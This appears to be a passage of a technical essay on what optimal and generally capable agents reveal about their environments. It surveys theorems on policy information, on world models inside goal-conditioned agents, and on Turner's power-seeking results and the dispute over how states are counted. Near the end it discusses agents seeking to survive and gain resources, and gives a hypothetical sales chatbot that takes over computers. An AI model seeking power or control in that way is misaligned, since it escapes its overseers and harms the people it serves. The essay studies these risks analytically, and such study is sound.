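The proof shows that each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Take two policies, π and π′, and an environment x. In every state where the policies choose different actions, swap the effects of those two actions and call the result x′. Following π in x produces the same movements between states as following π′ in x′. Since rewards depend only on the state, π has the same value in x as π′ has in x′. The swap also pairs every other policy in x with a policy of equal value in x′, so π is optimal in x exactly when π′ is optimal in x′.

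Swapping twice restores the original environment, and the prior gives x and x′ equal weight. The set of environments in which π is optimal therefore has the same prior probability as the set for π′. This holds for any pair of policies, so each of the mⁿ sets has probability 1/mⁿ, provided ties don't matter.

Two policies have exactly equal values with probability zero under the uniform prior. The difference between their values is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. This difference is not zero everywhere, because one can always build an environment in which one of the policies reaches the best state more often.

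With three states and two actions, a and b, there are eight policies. Suppose state 3 gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and only the next step counts. The probabilities of moving to state 3 might be:

| From | Action a | Action b | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | a |
| State 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | b |
| State 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | a |

The best policy is a, b, a, listing the actions for states 1, 2 and 3 in order. Swapping the two actions in state 2 changes the best policy to a, a, a. Each of the eight policies is optimal in one eighth of all environments, so learning which one is best gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits, or one bit per state.

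Three bits is very little compared with the environment's nm(n − 1) = 12 free parameters. Each of the six state-action pairs has a probability distribution over three next states, and two numbers determine each distribution because the three probabilities add up to 1. The gap widens in larger environments. With 100 states and four actions, the best policy gives 200 bits and the environment has 39,600 parameters.

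The result doesn't depend on the reward function or on γ. It also holds for average reward, and for a finite horizon under a minor condition. An observer who already thinks some actions are more likely to be best learns less. For example, if the observer is already 90% sure that a is better in state 1, learning the best action there gives 0.47 bits on average instead of 1.

The theorem applies only to exactly optimal policies without memory, in environments where the agent sees the state. It doesn't cover rewards that depend on the action, because they break the symmetry. This excludes the skipper with the old boat, who earns 1 for fishing and 0 for staying idle in the same state. Harwood and colleagues leave nearly optimal policies as an open problem.

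### What competence at many goals reveals

An agent that can pursue many different goals reveals much more about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that receives a goal as part of its input. The environment is an MDP without rewards, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach state 5, then take action b", or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth d, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

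To estimate the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′, one can give the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. The agent first chooses "left" or "right", then tries a in s 20 times. It must reach s′ at most k times if it chose "left", or more than k times if it chose "right". Its choice shows which outcome it treats as more probable. If P = 0.35, the probability of six or fewer successes is 0.42, and the probability of seven or fewer is 0.60. A perfect agent therefore chooses "right" at k = 6 and "left" at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/20 = 0.35.

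Richens and colleagues prove that for a deterministic agent the error of such an estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

At P = 0.35 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.05 for goals of depth 201 and 0.005 for goals of depth 20,001. Rare events are harder to recover. At P = 0.001 and depth 201, the bound is about 0.003, which is larger than P itself, so an agent could meet the standard without having learned that the event is possible.

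Richens and colleagues ran an experiment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. They could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√d, where d is the depth of the goals the agents had mastered.

The behaviour of a myopic agent, which pursues goals only for the very next step, provably places no bound on any transition probability. However the agent acts, its behaviour would also be optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effect, and that shared effect could be anything.

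This does not contradict the table above, in which a policy that looks one step ahead gives three bits, because the two results measure different things. Learning that a beats b in state 1 rules out half of the prior, which is one bit, but each of the two probabilities could still be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues supports the claim that a generally capable agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of its environment. This is narrower than their conclusion that there is no way to train such an agent without it learning a model. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. The result also depends heavily on the choice of goals. Achieving them is like always betting correctly on how often an event will occur, and someone who can do that knows the event's probability almost by definition. Harwood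 and colleagues find this class of goals unnatural, which is partly why they study a single reward function instead.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) simplifies the goals to a choice between r successes in a row and t failures in a row. These have probabilities Pʳ and (1 − P)ᵗ, so the agent's choice shows which is more likely. With P = 0.35 and t = 10, the agent prefers four successes to ten failures, but ten failures to five successes. These two choices place P between 0.346 and 0.382. For deterministic agents, the error falls almost in proportion to 1/d, much faster than 1/√d.

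Cifuentes also extends the original method to agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below ½. This limit is needed because an agent allowed to fail half the time could toss a coin between "left" and "right" for every k, and its choices would reveal nothing.

### When the agent sees only part of the state

Cifuentes proves that an agent can reveal the transition probabilities between states even if it sees nothing. After its first move, the agent can achieve the either-or goals by acting at random, because there is no deadline and it will eventually have tried action a in state s often enough. It needs knowledge only to choose between "left" and "right", and it may achieve a goal without noticing.

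The result depends on stating the goals in terms of hidden states. If the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden dynamics. Cifuentes also suspects that the result could fail if the agent had to act quickly.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, takes the opposite approach and asks only about observations. The agent bets on whether a given sequence of actions will lead to a given observation. Suppose the actions lead to that observation with probability 0.85 after one history and 0.15 after another. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories must bet the same way. If it bets "yes", it does as well as possible after the first history, but after the second it wins with probability 0.15 instead of 0.85, a shortfall of 82%. Its average shortfall over the two histories is 41%, and randomising its bets doesn't reduce this. An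 agent with low average regret must therefore remember which of the two histories occurred.

In such a bet, an agent chooses "yes" whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9, so its choice doesn't show which it is. Nayebi recovers the probability by letting the agent choose between the bet and lotteries with known odds. With ten lotteries whose odds are evenly spaced, a perfect agent's choices determine the probability to within about 0.05. But even perfect predictions of observations may not determine the transition probabilities between hidden states, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations.

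*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. Suppose two environments share a crossroads that every good policy reaches after two steps, but the correct turning differs between them, and a wrong turning is worth at least 10 less. With γ = 0.9, if the agent's value is within ½ × 0.9² × 10 = 4.05 of the best possible in both environments, its memory at the crossroads must differ between them. The agent need not remember differences that never change the best action.

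### Whether the choice of states is free

The universal prior measures an environment's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it, which depends on the programming language. The size of an MDP usually means its number of states, which depends on how the modeller defines them. Any environment becomes fully observed if the state is the whole history, but with two actions, two observations and 50 steps, there are about 10³⁰ full-length histories. Planning is then in P only because its running time is measured relative to the length of this enormous description.

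The practical benefit of a small set of states is that the agent doesn't have to evaluate the same plan twice when two routes lead to the same state, as the forum post *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?* points out.

The choice of states matters most for claims about what optimal policies have in common. Alex Turner's power-seeking theorems hold the states, actions and transitions fixed and vary the reward function. In the environment below, once the agent reaches one of the end states A to D, it stays there forever.

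```
start ── down ───> A
  └───── right ──> junction ──> B
                      └───────> fork ──> C
                                  └────> D
```

When γ is close to 1, almost all of the return comes from the end state. If the rewards of the four end states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest. Going right leaves three of the four end states reachable, so it is optimal for about three quarters of reward functions. This is a precise version of the informal argument that agents with very different goals would all try to stay alive or gain resources, since both keep options open.

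Critics object that the result depends on how one counts states. If A is really a million states that look alike, almost every reward function favours going down. Adding an unused log of all the agent's past actions to the state removes the tendency altogether. No two action sequences then lead to the same state, and if the same number of actions is always available, the graph becomes a regular tree. After any number of steps, as many histories begin with "down" as with "right", so neither is favoured.

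Turner replies that the number of states is a matter of fact once we know how the agent receives observations and sends out actions. In the video game Pac-Man, the state might be the image on the screen, and the game's program determines which image follows each action. If "game over" were a million states, the agent would receive a million different inputs there, and a reward function could distinguish between them. We can check this claim, and it is false for Pac-Man. If it were true, Turner says, most optimal policies really would let the ghosts catch Pac-Man.

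One critic answers that this only moves the choice to the agent's designer, who decides what counts as an observation. A crude design for Pac-Man could have just three states, "start", "caught" and "alive and well", and then survival would offer no more options than being caught. The need for good performance rules out this design, but it may not single out one design as correct. Turner accepts that many designs are possible, but argues that someone who wants to predict a particular agent has to use that agent's own inputs and outputs.

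Another critic gives the example of a chatbot that sells things, in a model where the state records the position of every atom on Earth and each message leaves a permanent trace. The graph is again a regular tree, so the theorems predict no tendency to seek power. Yet a chatbot that maximises a customer's payments might do best by taking over computers. Turner replies that the example concerns one reward function, while the theorems are about most of them. The critic doubts that "most" is the right standard, because designers are more likely to choose reward functions with short descriptions.

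I think the last point is the crux.

Splitting A into a million copies favours going down only if each copy gets its own independent reward. If all the copies share one reward, going right is still optimal for three quarters of reward functions. Likewise, a diary changes nothing if no reward depends on its contents. Dividing the environment into states differently changes what most optimal policies do only when it also changes which reward functions count as typical.

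The measure n log m behaves in the same way. Splitting one of three states into two copies raises it from 3 bits to 4 if the observer's prior treats the copies as unrelated. If the prior treats them as identical, the best action is the same in both, so the best policy still gives the observer 3 bits.
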